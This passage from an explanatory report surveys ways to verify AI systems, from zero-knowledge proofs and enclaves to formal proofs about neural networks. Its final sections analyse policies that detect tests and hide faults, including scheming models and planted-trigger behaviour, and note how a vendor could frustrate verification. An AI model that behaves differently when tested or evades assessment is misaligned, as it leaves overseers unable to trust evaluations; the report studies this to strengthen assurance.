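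An overstatement of three points might produce mismatches on only 1% of answers, fewer than an honest developer would have. In general, the gap must exceed twice the average disagreement, which Couteau and colleagues write as $\kappa$. With $\eta=g-2\kappa$, the developer's work grows as $1/\eta^2$ and the assessor's as $g/\eta^2$. When the graders disagree on 2% of answers, narrowing the gap from ten points to five shrinks $\eta$ from six points to one, which multiplies the developer's work by 36 and the assessor's by 18.

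Both sides could avoid the problem by using the same LLM judge with the same instructions. Their grades would then match almost perfectly, but the rechecks could not reveal the judge's mistakes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Rechecking also depends on the assessor querying the same model that produced the developer's results. Statistical tests of model identity give some evidence of this, but a determined provider can defeat them. A *zero-knowledge proof* gives much stronger evidence without revealing the weights.

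As *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains, the developer first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that binds the developer to them. The developer then writes the model's computation as equations in modular arithmetic and proves that it knows weights that match the fingerprint, along with intermediate values that satisfy every equation.

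Most of the equations are long sums, because multiplying matrices means adding up products. The *sumcheck protocol* lets the assessor check a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds. In each round the assessor sends a random number, the developer replies with a simple polynomial, and the number of remaining terms halves. A developer that starts from a false total will almost certainly contradict itself by the end. For functions awkward to express as arithmetic, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

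All this takes far longer than running the model, since the proof has to account for every intermediate value and AI chips aren't designed for this kind of arithmetic. The table lists some reported speeds, but the machines, security levels and input lengths differ, so the comparison is only rough.

| System | Largest model in the reported tests | Tokens processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 |
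| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | about 1.5 |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | 1.4 |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 111 |

*zkGPT* and DeepProve ran on ordinary processors and the other three ran on graphics processors (GPUs), which explains part of the difference. FlashProve's model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token.

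*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and takes 92.5 seconds, which is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without a proof. If each of the chatbot's 10,000 question-and-answer pairs took 4,096 tokens, proving them all would cost about $640. The developer could instead commit to all the answers and then prove only the 300 that the assessor picks, for about $19. For a model of this size, the doctors would cost far more than the proofs.

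Sable is not zero-knowledge, however. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights.

FlashProve, Anthropic's provable inference prototype, hides the model's weights. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way for customers to check that nobody has secretly substituted another model. It takes 70 to 95 times the work of running the model alone, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

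By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the token the model ranks highest after a given text. This is enough for a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers. An optional setting checks every token of a longer reply, but by a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, and Angell and colleagues' experiments showed that sampled answers can be harmful even when the top answer is a refusal. Solberg points out that FlashProve also accepts a reply that someone has cut short as a valid shorter reply.

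Both systems prove facts about a whole-number version of the model, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The effect on test scores may be small, since Solberg found differences of at most 1.7 points on two standard benchmarks for two Qwen3 models. But if a developer proves its results with the whole-number version and serves customers the original, it has certified a different policy from the one customers use.

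*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a test score more directly. The developer commits to a model, the assessor supplies a 512-token text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations the system covers took about 131 seconds, not counting the time to commit to the weights.

Proofs take much less computation if the assessor accepts some chance of missing a fraud. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses the same principle as rechecking. The developer commits to every intermediate value, then reveals only those on randomly chosen paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. Each check reveals the weights on its path, so the method suits a developer that can tolerate some disclosure.

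*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen layers instead, and includes a single run on a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. If a developer falsified one layer in every run and the assessor checked eight at random in each run, the chance of exposing the fraud would be 10% after one run and about 96% after 30.

### Attested hardware

A developer can also run the evaluation inside a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave. This is a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it or interfere with the programs inside. The chip signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded, using a key that nobody can extract.

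*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such an enclave to keep the model secret from the assessor and the test secret from the developer. The assessor checks the signed statement and uploads an encrypted test, and the developer uploads the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and signs a record containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test. This record then goes into a public log. Later, another enclave can serve the model to customers and sign each answer, so customers can check that it came from the tested model. The developer can't train the model on the test questions because it never sees them.

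The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's servers at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The paper's summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the processors without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. The prototype ran at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU.

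Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times. At the time, such enclaves could not span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. Because of memory limits, the prototype used a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. As with the whole-number models, the signed result applies only to the version tested.

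Enclaves require trust in the hardware maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack them. The parties can repeat the audit on hardware from several makers, so that faking the result would require compromising every enclave. But this puts the weights and the test questions at greater risk, because compromising any one enclave is enough to leak them.

### From the test questions to real use

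A developer can prove that its chatbot answered 60% of the test questions correctly, but those questions may differ from the ones patients ask. Couteau and colleagues measure this difference by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest gap, over all sets of questions, between the probability that a test question falls in the set and the probability that a patient's question does. If the distance is at most one percentage point, the chatbot's overall accuracy in use is within one point of its accuracy in the test. The protocol doesn't measure this distance, so someone has to establish it separately, which may take as many real questions as the generated ones were meant to replace.

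Even a small distance can matter for small groups. If the whole one-point difference falls on a group that asks 5% of the questions, the chatbot's accuracy for that group could be 20 points lower than in the test. Couteau and colleagues warn that generated data may represent minorities especially poorly.

A proof about test results covers only the inputs that were tested. Even a cryptographic proof that the toy antenna controller gave eleven safe answers would not reveal its spike.

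## Formal proof when the weights are handed over

An assessor who has the controller's weights can find the spike without querying the controller. The formula contains four terms of the form $\max(0,\cdot)$, and its slope changes only where one of them switches on, at loads of 0.4, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74. Between those loads the tilt follows a straight line, so it must be highest at one of these four loads or at an end of the range. The assessor only has to calculate the tilt at six loads, and at 0.73 it is 5.165 degrees. If all six values had been 1 degree or less, the same calculation would have proved that the controller keeps to the limit at every load.

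A real policy has many inputs and hundreds or thousands of such terms, so nobody can list all the places where its slope changes. Formal verification tools are designed to provide the same certainty without listing them.

### The question a proof answers

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe the basic problem with three ingredients: a network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of forbidden outputs. The assessor has to show that

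$$\text{no } x\in X \text{ gives } f(x)\in Y$$

In one of their examples, a robot reads its distance sensors and then goes forward, left or right. Suppose an obstacle stands directly ahead. $X$ contains every set of readings that sensor noise could produce in that position, and $Y$ contains every output in which "forward" gets the highest score. A proof shows that the robot will not choose "forward" for any noise within the stated limits.

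The assessor needs the weights and this specification, but not the training record. The result has no confidence level and doesn't depend on how often each input occurs in use. However, somebody has to write $X$ and $Y$ as formulas, because a verifier can't use a specification like "the robot behaves sensibly near people".

### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, and the output

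$$y=\text{ReLU}(a-b)+\text{ReLU}(b-a)$$

Here $\text{ReLU}(z)$, the most common building block in these networks, means $\max(0,z)$. A ReLU unit is *active* when its input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. We want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.

The simplest method computes an interval for each quantity. Both $a-b$ and $b-a$ lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question. It allows both units to output 1 at once, which can't happen because $a-b$ and $b-a$ are never both positive.

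Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack. If $a\ge b$, the second unit gives zero and $y=a-b$, which is at most 1. If $a<b$, the first unit gives zero and $y=b-a$, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the property always holds.

An assessor who could only send 299 random queries would also see no violations, but could conclude only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of inputs cause one. The proof rules out violations altogether.

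There is also a way to prove the property without splitting. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is at most $(z+1)/2$, the straight line that joins the ends of its graph. Using this line for both units gives

$$y\le\frac{(a-b)+1}{2}+\frac{(b-a)+1}{2}=1$$

The inputs cancel because the lines, unlike the intervals, keep track of how each unit depends on $a$ and $b$.

### How verification tools work

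*Constraint solving* expresses the question as a set of constraints. Each ReLU unit with input $z$ and output $r$ must satisfy either $z\ge 0$ and $r=z$, or $z\le 0$ and $r=0$. The tool adds the constraints that the input lies in $X$ and the output in $Y$, then searches for values that satisfy them all. Any solution includes an input that breaks the property, which the vendor can confirm by running the policy. If the tool establishes that no solution exists, it has proved the property.

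One version, *mixed-integer programming*, writes each either-or choice with a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1. If $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the conditions are

$$r\ge 0,\qquad r\ge z,\qquad r\le u\,\delta,\qquad r\le z-l(1-\delta)$$

Setting $\delta=1$ forces $r=z$, and setting $\delta=0$ forces $r=0$. Everything else is linear, so standard optimisation software can search through the choices.

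*Bound propagation* pushes intervals or lines through the network one layer at a time, as in the hand calculation. It is fast and runs well on graphics processors. If the resulting range of outputs doesn't overlap $Y$, the property holds. If it does overlap, the policy may give a forbidden output or the bounds may just be loose, and the method can't determine which.

*Branch-and-bound* handles those undecided cases. The tool splits the input region in two, or splits on whether a particular unit is active, and computes new bounds for each part. It drops every part where the bounds prove the property and splits the others again. A network with $n$ ReLU units can need up to $2^n$ parts.

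A tool is *sound* if it never reports a proof of something false, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Bound propagation is sound, but Marzari and colleagues note that it is complete only when combined with exhaustive branching or an exact solver.

### Aircraft advice and the 2026 competition

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that compute which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs describing the two aircraft, 300 ReLU units in six layers, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. The 300 units have about $2\times10^{90}$ combinations of active and inactive states, too many to check one by one.

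Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, making 186 cases. The first verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) limited each case to 116 seconds. Three tools settled all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a violation in 47.

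The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on this and some other sets of cases. The tool combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound.

| Networks | Cases | Proved | Violated | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 units each | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two text classifiers, 128 hidden units each | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
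| Road sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers, cases chosen partly for difficulty | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The largest network in the table was not difficult to verify, so feasibility depends on the set $X$ as much as on network size. In the image tests, $X$ contains one picture and every altered version of it within a stated limit. If the limit is tight, most units are either always active or always inactive across $X$, and the tool never has to split on them.

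The way a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more units that switch on and off within $X$. Ladner and colleagues used it to make 120 harder test cases. The two best tools settled all of them, but the third settled only 78%. A vendor who wanted to frustrate an assessor could rewrite its network in the same way and still truthfully say that it had handed over the weights.

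Some developers also make proofs easier by training a network to give provable answers, though this makes it less accurate. One such classifier in the competition labels 57% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35% keep the right label when every pixel value changes by up to 8 steps out of 255.

### Errors in the verifier

An assessor who reports a proof also relies on the program that produced it. In the competition's regular track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool gave 955 of these answers, but NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning an AI model wrote the code from instructions in ordinary language.

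An assessor can reduce this risk by running two unrelated tools. It would be better if each tool wrote out its proof so that a much simpler program could check it. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

Rounding can also cause errors, because most verification methods reason about exact numbers, while the software that runs the policy rounds at every step. A property proved with a tiny margin can therefore fail when the policy runs. The organisers fixed one version of the software to judge counterexamples, and they admit that no ruling on the closest cases can hold for every implementation. The assessor can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 0.99 degrees for a controller that must stay within 1 degree.

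### Why some proofs may always be slow

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case could also be used to quickly solve a large family of difficult problems. One of them, 3-SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$". One set of cases in the competition consists of 3-SAT problems written as networks.

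To translate the puzzle into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause above fails only when $p=0$, $q=0$ and $r=1$, which is also the only case where $\text{ReLU}(r-p-q)$ is 1 instead of 0. The network has one such unit for each clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum, which reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, so the second output adds up $x-\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ over all inputs, which is zero only if each input is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that can determine whether the first output ever reaches 1 while the second is zero has solved the puzzle.

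In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, with a machine-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). This removes the usual reason for believing that the worst verification problems need exponential time. Verification is still NP-hard, though, and the result doesn't by itself speed up any existing tool.

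NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which an assessor may never meet. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 of the translated puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. But the assessor can't know before starting whether a proof will take a second or a year, so the work is hard to price or schedule.

### From one decision to a whole flight

A policy can make an acceptable choice at every moment and still cause a collision, because small errors add up. To prove something about whole episodes, the assessor also needs a model of the environment, a rule $s_{t+1}=E(s_t,a_t)$ that gives the next state from the current state and action.

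The verifier begins with the set of all permitted starting states. It computes every action the policy might take from that set, then every state that could follow, and repeats this for each time step. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, no episode can reach it. But each set is slightly too large, and the excess grows from step to step.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, applied four tools to 12 control problems of this kind, each with equations for the physical system. One problem involves VerticalCAS (VCAS), which advises a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below, and the two must stay at least 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds.

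The advice leaves the pilot some choice about how hard to accelerate. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, checked two assumptions about that choice, each in under a quarter of a second.

| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
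| 22.5 | Proved safe | Violation found |
| 25.5 | Violation found | Violation found |
| 28.5 | Violation found | Violation found |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks can be proved safe or unsafe, depending on what the assessor assumes about the pilot. The results in neither column prove the original requirement, which covers every possible series of choices.

In another problem, a spacecraft docking task, the simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's sets grew so large that after 95 seconds it had found neither a proof nor a violation. For a robot steering round an obstacle, the proof took 412 seconds with an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds with one trained to be easy to verify.

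CORA also has a tick in the results table for the problem of balancing a pole on a cart. But it proved this property only after shrinking the range of each of the four starting quantities to 40% of the original. The proof therefore covers $0.4^4$, or about 2.6%, of the original starting states. Anyone who relies on such a proof needs to check exactly which starting states it covers, as well as the verdict.

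Some policies choose randomly between actions. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) prove an upper limit on the probability that such a policy fails within a given number of steps. They group similar states, calculate the lowest and highest probability of each action within each group, and assume the worst combination of probabilities within those ranges. For example, if the probability of a disastrous action is at most 0.2% in every reachable group, the probability of disaster within ten steps is at most $1-0.998^{10}$, or about 2%. This limit holds for each starting state, whereas a statistical limit from test runs applies to an average over starting states.

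All these results depend on the accuracy of the equations. Engineers know the equations for aircraft motion well, so a closed-loop proof about collision avoidance can be convincing. But nobody has equations for how thousands of phone users will move around a city. For the antenna controller, the assessor would probably have to combine proofs about single tilt changes with statistical tests of whole days of operation.

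### Mapping the unsafe region

When a property fails, the developer and the operator will want to know which inputs in $X$ lead to forbidden outputs. The operator could then switch the policy off in those situations, and the developer could retrain it for them. Computing the whole set of these inputs is harder than finding a single violation.

Marzari and colleagues compare four methods on VCAS. Here they look only at single decisions and not at whole flights.

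| Method | Share of the unsafe region found | Approximation error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 seconds |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 seconds |

The exact method took 1 hour 45 minutes, and ε-ProVe was nearly 10,000 times as fast. It is faster because it uses random samples, so its guarantee holds only with a stated probability. It also misses almost a tenth of the unsafe region. If 2% of states were unsafe and the operator blocked everything ε-ProVe found, about 0.2% of all states would be unsafe and still unblocked.

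That may be good enough to decide where to retrain a policy, but it would be a weak basis for a certificate. The advantage also shrinks on harder tasks. ε-ProVe needed 260 seconds to find 85% of the unsafe region on a task in which aircraft have to get back into formation.

### Randomised smoothing

An assessor who can only query a policy can't prove anything about it, but can build a new policy around it and obtain a guarantee for the new one. *Randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, does this for policies that choose from a list of answers. It sends the original policy many copies of each input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer.

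Suppose the noise on each number in the input follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, and $p_B$ an upper limit on the probability of any other. Then the smoothed policy gives the same answer for every input within a distance

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes 2.33. If the assessor knows only $p_A$, then $p_B$ can be at most $1-p_A$, and the formula simplifies to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

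The formula works because moving the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies without changing its shape. In the worst case, a shift by a distance $d$ lowers the probability of the top answer from $\Phi(z)$ to $\Phi(z-d/\sigma)$, where $z=\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The top answer therefore keeps its majority as long as $d < \sigma z$.

For example, suppose a classifier reads images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the assessor adds noise with $\sigma=0.25$. The assessor decides in advance to test the answer "stop sign", and the classifier gives that answer for all 299 noisy copies. At 95% confidence, $p_A$ is at least 99%, so $R=0.25\times2.33\approx0.58$.

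This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A single pixel value could change by 0.58 without affecting the smoothed answer. But if all 150,528 values in a VGG16 image changed equally, each could change by only 0.0015, less than half of one brightness step. More queries raise $R$ only slowly. Even if a million noisy copies all got the same answer, $R$ would rise only to about 1.1.

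The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed policy, not to the vendor's original. Suppose the operator of the toy antenna controller smoothed it by adding noise of 0.05 to the load and taking the median output, a version of the method for numerical outputs. At a load of 0.73, only about 13% of the noisy copies would produce a tilt above 1 degree, and the median would be about 0.17 degrees. This would remove the spike from the smoothed controller but leave it in the original. To benefit from the guarantee, the operator has to use the smoothed version in service and send many queries for each decision. Marzari and colleagues add that the method relies on restrictive assumptions about noise or was designed for classification.

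### Proofs about a copy

The assessor can also use queries to build a simple copy of the policy, called a *surrogate*, and then prove properties of the copy. The formulas that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Liu and Yang's stroke models are surrogates.

*On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) applies formal methods to an agent that crosses a grid of 36 cells while an opponent tries to collide with it. After training, the researchers used the agent's internal table of action values to build a *Markov chain*, a table with the probability of moving from each cell to each other cell. They used a program called PRISM to calculate, for example, the probability that the agent reaches its goal within 100 steps. An assessor without access to the action values would have to estimate the probabilities in the chain from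 observed moves.

PRISM's answer is exact for the Markov chain, but the agent may behave differently from the chain. In the toy antenna example, the formula without the spike would be a surrogate that matches the controller on all eleven queries and provably keeps to the limit, even though the controller breaks the limit.

The assessor can measure how often the copy and the policy disagree. If they agree on 299 random inputs, then at 95% confidence they disagree on fewer than 1% of inputs. Since the copy provably never breaks the limit, the policy can break it only where the two disagree, so the same bound applies to how often the policy breaks the limit. For a single property, though, the proof about the copy adds nothing, because the assessor could get the same figure by checking the limit directly on the policy's answers to those 299 inputs.

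The surrogate becomes useful when there are many properties to prove, because one measurement of its disagreement with the policy covers every property the assessor proves for the surrogate, including any added later. But small differences accumulate over long episodes. If the surrogate and the policy disagree on 1% of steps, up to 63% of 100-step episodes may go differently.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers the same approach for language models. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and gives each piece of text a score. Mathematicians know a great deal about what such machines can do. A proof about the automaton would apply to the language model only as far as the two agree.

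### How far proofs reach into language models

Language models are built from *transformers*. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as still "at a very early stage". The main difficulty is attention, the step that determines how much each word influences the others. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network only multiplies inputs by fixed weights.

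Suppose $q$ and $k$ each lie between −1 and 1, and the verifier needs a simple upper bound on their product. One valid bound is $q-k+1$, but at $q=1$ and $k=-1$ it gives 3, while the product is −1. Another is $k-q+1$, which is exact at that point but gives 3 at $q=-1$ and $k=1$, where the product is also −1. Earlier work always used one of the two. Liu and colleagues use whichever is lower and write that choice with a ReLU, so that existing methods for ReLU networks can handle it. This gave tighter bounds in most of their 1,400 tests, which used small classifiers and TinyBERT, a compact language model.

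Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, working with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers tried to certify that the model's behaviour, such as which word an attention step focuses on most, would stay the same if every number in the embeddings varied by up to 0.001 or 0.002.

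Changes this small reach only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest other token. The set $X$ therefore contains only one sentence, the original, along with many points that don't correspond to any text. A certificate for $X$ doesn't cover inputs in which a user has changed a word.

For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues also estimate part of the error from samples and multiply that estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 checks and call their results sound, but an estimate from samples is not a proof, even with a safety factor. They also have a fully proved bound for that error, but on a small test model it was at least 75 times as large as the estimate.

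On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, the method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. A search for counterexamples found none in 91% of cases, so many of the uncertified cases may have no counterexamples. Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model in the published zero-knowledge tests, has more than 1,000 times as many weights.

### The case for and against guarantees for general AI

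*Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI* is a position paper by Singh and Chawla (2025). The argument for proofs is that the alternatives are weak. A model that answers billions of questions will receive inputs that no tester thought of, and no number of passed tests can rule out a rare failure. A proof would cover those inputs too, and the checker would not need to trust the developer or guess what users will ask.

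Supporters can also point to how quickly the tools have improved. Proofs for ACAS Xu that once took days now take less than two minutes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that today's exact methods work only for small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of weights.

A proof needs a precise statement of what to prove, and faster tools would not supply one. For the antenna controller, $Y$ is "more than 1 degree". Nobody has a formula for "harmful advice", or for the set of all sentences that mean the same as a given one. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* finds that no adequate mathematical description of such rewordings exists yet.

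The assessor could define $Y$ as whatever a second network, trained to recognise harmful text, marks as harmful. The specification would then be precise, but a proof would inherit the second network's mistakes. If that network recognised only a fifth of harmful answers, a valid proof would not rule out the other four fifths.

Language models also choose their words at random, so a useful guarantee would often be a limit on the probability of a bad answer. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work on certifying transformers deals with small changes to the input rather than rare events. Once a model acts over many steps, the proof also needs a model of its environment, which for a chatbot includes the people it talks to.

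On present evidence, the sceptics are right to doubt that a general-purpose model can be proved safe. Stating the property to be proved will probably remain difficult for longer than computing the proof. But supporters of formal proof can still prove things about smaller parts of the system around the model.

The competition included, for example, two text classifiers, one that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and one that recognises medical questions. A developer could use such a classifier to screen what users send to a large model. For each of 1,080 groups of reworded sentences, the competition asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a region of embeddings around the group. The best tools settled every case, and in 61% of them the classifier gave a wrong answer somewhere in the region. Some of those wrong answers may be at points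 that match no real sentence. Even so, the developer learns exactly where the filter is weak, and no one can prove nearly as much about the large model.

A *shield* is a separate component that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks or changes the unsafe ones. Suppose a bank's AI agent can send money only through ordinary software that rejects any transfer above £500. The assessor can then read that software and prove that no single transfer will exceed £500, without examining the agent. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated shields for trained policies mainly in small, simple environments. A shield also works only where a rule can recognise the harm. The bank's software would stop a transfer of £600, but not a false statement that persuades the customer to send the money personally.

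## Policies that behave differently when tested

For harms that no shield can recognise, the assessor has to rely on tests. Test results are a useful guide only if the policy behaves the same way in service as it does in testing. *Conditional behaviour* appears only when a particular condition holds, so tests won't reveal it if they never create that condition.

A policy can behave differently when tested even if nobody intended it to. Suppose the antenna controller was trained in a simulator that rounds every load to two decimal places, and it behaves erratically when a load has more digits. If the assessor's test bench also rounds to two places, the controller can pass any number of tests there and still fail on its first day in a real network, where loads aren't rounded.

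### Why test results can't separate two policies

The toy antenna controller gave the same eleven answers with and without its spike. When two policies agree on every input tried, the assessor can't tell from the test results alone which one is on the server.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, describes the problem with a hidden variable $r$, which is either "test" or "use". Compare a policy that always acts safely with one that follows this rule:

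$$\pi(a\mid x,r)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid x) & \text{if } r=\text{test}\\ \pi_{\text{bad}}(a\mid x) & \text{if } r=\text{use}\end{cases}$$

The assessor records inputs $x$ and actions $a$, always with $r$ set to "test". Any given test record is as likely under one policy as under the other. Harder or more inventive tests don't help as long as something still marks them as tests.

The toy controller's spike is less of a problem. It depends only on the load, so loads drawn at random from real traffic will eventually trigger it.

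The reasoning is valid, but an assessor can change the situation it describes. The assessor can observe the policy in real use, or look at evidence other than its answers, such as the weights or the training record. The assessor can also try to make tests so realistic that the policy cannot distinguish them from real use.

A short calculation shows how realistic the tests would have to be. Suppose tests and real cases are equally common, and let $g$ be the probability that the best possible guesser, seeing exactly what the policy sees, can tell which is which. Then

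$$\left|P_{\text{test}}(\text{fail})-P_{\text{use}}(\text{fail})\right|\le 2g-1$$

To see why, suppose someone guesses "use" whenever the policy fails and "test" whenever it doesn't. If the policy fails more often in use, the guess is right with probability one half plus half the gap, and this probability can't exceed $g$. If it fails more often in tests, swapping the two guesses gives the same bound.

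If the best guesser is right only half the time, there is no gap. At 51% accuracy the gap could be two percentage points, which is twice a tolerated failure probability of 1%, and at 60% it could be 20 points. Santos-Grueiro derives a related limit from the amount of information about $r$ in the model's internal representations, and warns that weak cues add up over a long interaction. If 101 independent cues are each correct 55% of the time, a majority vote is correct about 84% of the time.

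The assessor can't measure $g$. Even if a classifier fails to distinguish test prompts from real ones, the policy may distinguish them using a cue that the classifier missed.

An assessor could instead argue that the policy can't exploit such cues. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model can work out its own circumstances and get round oversight, and argues that a model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully once deployed. This argument gets weaker as models improve. It also doesn't cover conditional behaviour that needs no reasoning, such as a fixed response to a planted phrase.

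### What 500 clean tests do to a suspicion

Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a policy has an ordinary fault, which causes a failure once in 100 uses. Otherwise, the policy is sound and fails once in 100,000 uses. The assessor runs 500 tests and sees no failures.

The faulty policy would get through with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.66%. The sound one would get through about 99.5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the belief in the fault becomes

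$$\frac{0.10\times0.0066}{0.10\times0.0066+0.90\times0.995}\approx0.07\%$$

If the suspected fault never shows under test, the faulty policy is certain to pass, so the 0.0066 in the formula becomes 1 and the belief stays at about 10%. Most real suspicions probably fall between these two cases. The middle row of the table covers a policy that recognises nine tests in ten and hides its fault in those.

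| Suspected fault | Chance that a test shows it | Belief after 500 clean tests | Belief after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows equally in tests and use | 1% | 0.07% | Practically zero |
| Hidden in nine tests out of ten | 0.1% | 6.3% | 0.08% |
| Never shows under test | 0% | 10.0% | 10.5% |

The assessor therefore needs ten times as many tests to find a partly disguised fault, which may be feasible, but extra tests won't help find a fully disguised one.

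The belief in the last row even rises slightly, because a sound policy would occasionally fail a test and this one never does. After 100,000 clean tests, the belief would reach 23%. If this policy failed tests as often as a sound one, the belief would stay at exactly 10%.

The 10% is the assessor's judgement from before testing. A second assessor who started at 1% would end at about 1% after the same results. If the fault is one that tests don't reveal, the two will keep disagreeing until they find another kind of evidence.

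### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's cars are the best-known example of a product that passed official tests by detecting them. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that identified this test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

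In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in a laboratory, so repeating that test would never have exposed the problem. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so the high emissions weren't inherent to diesel engines.

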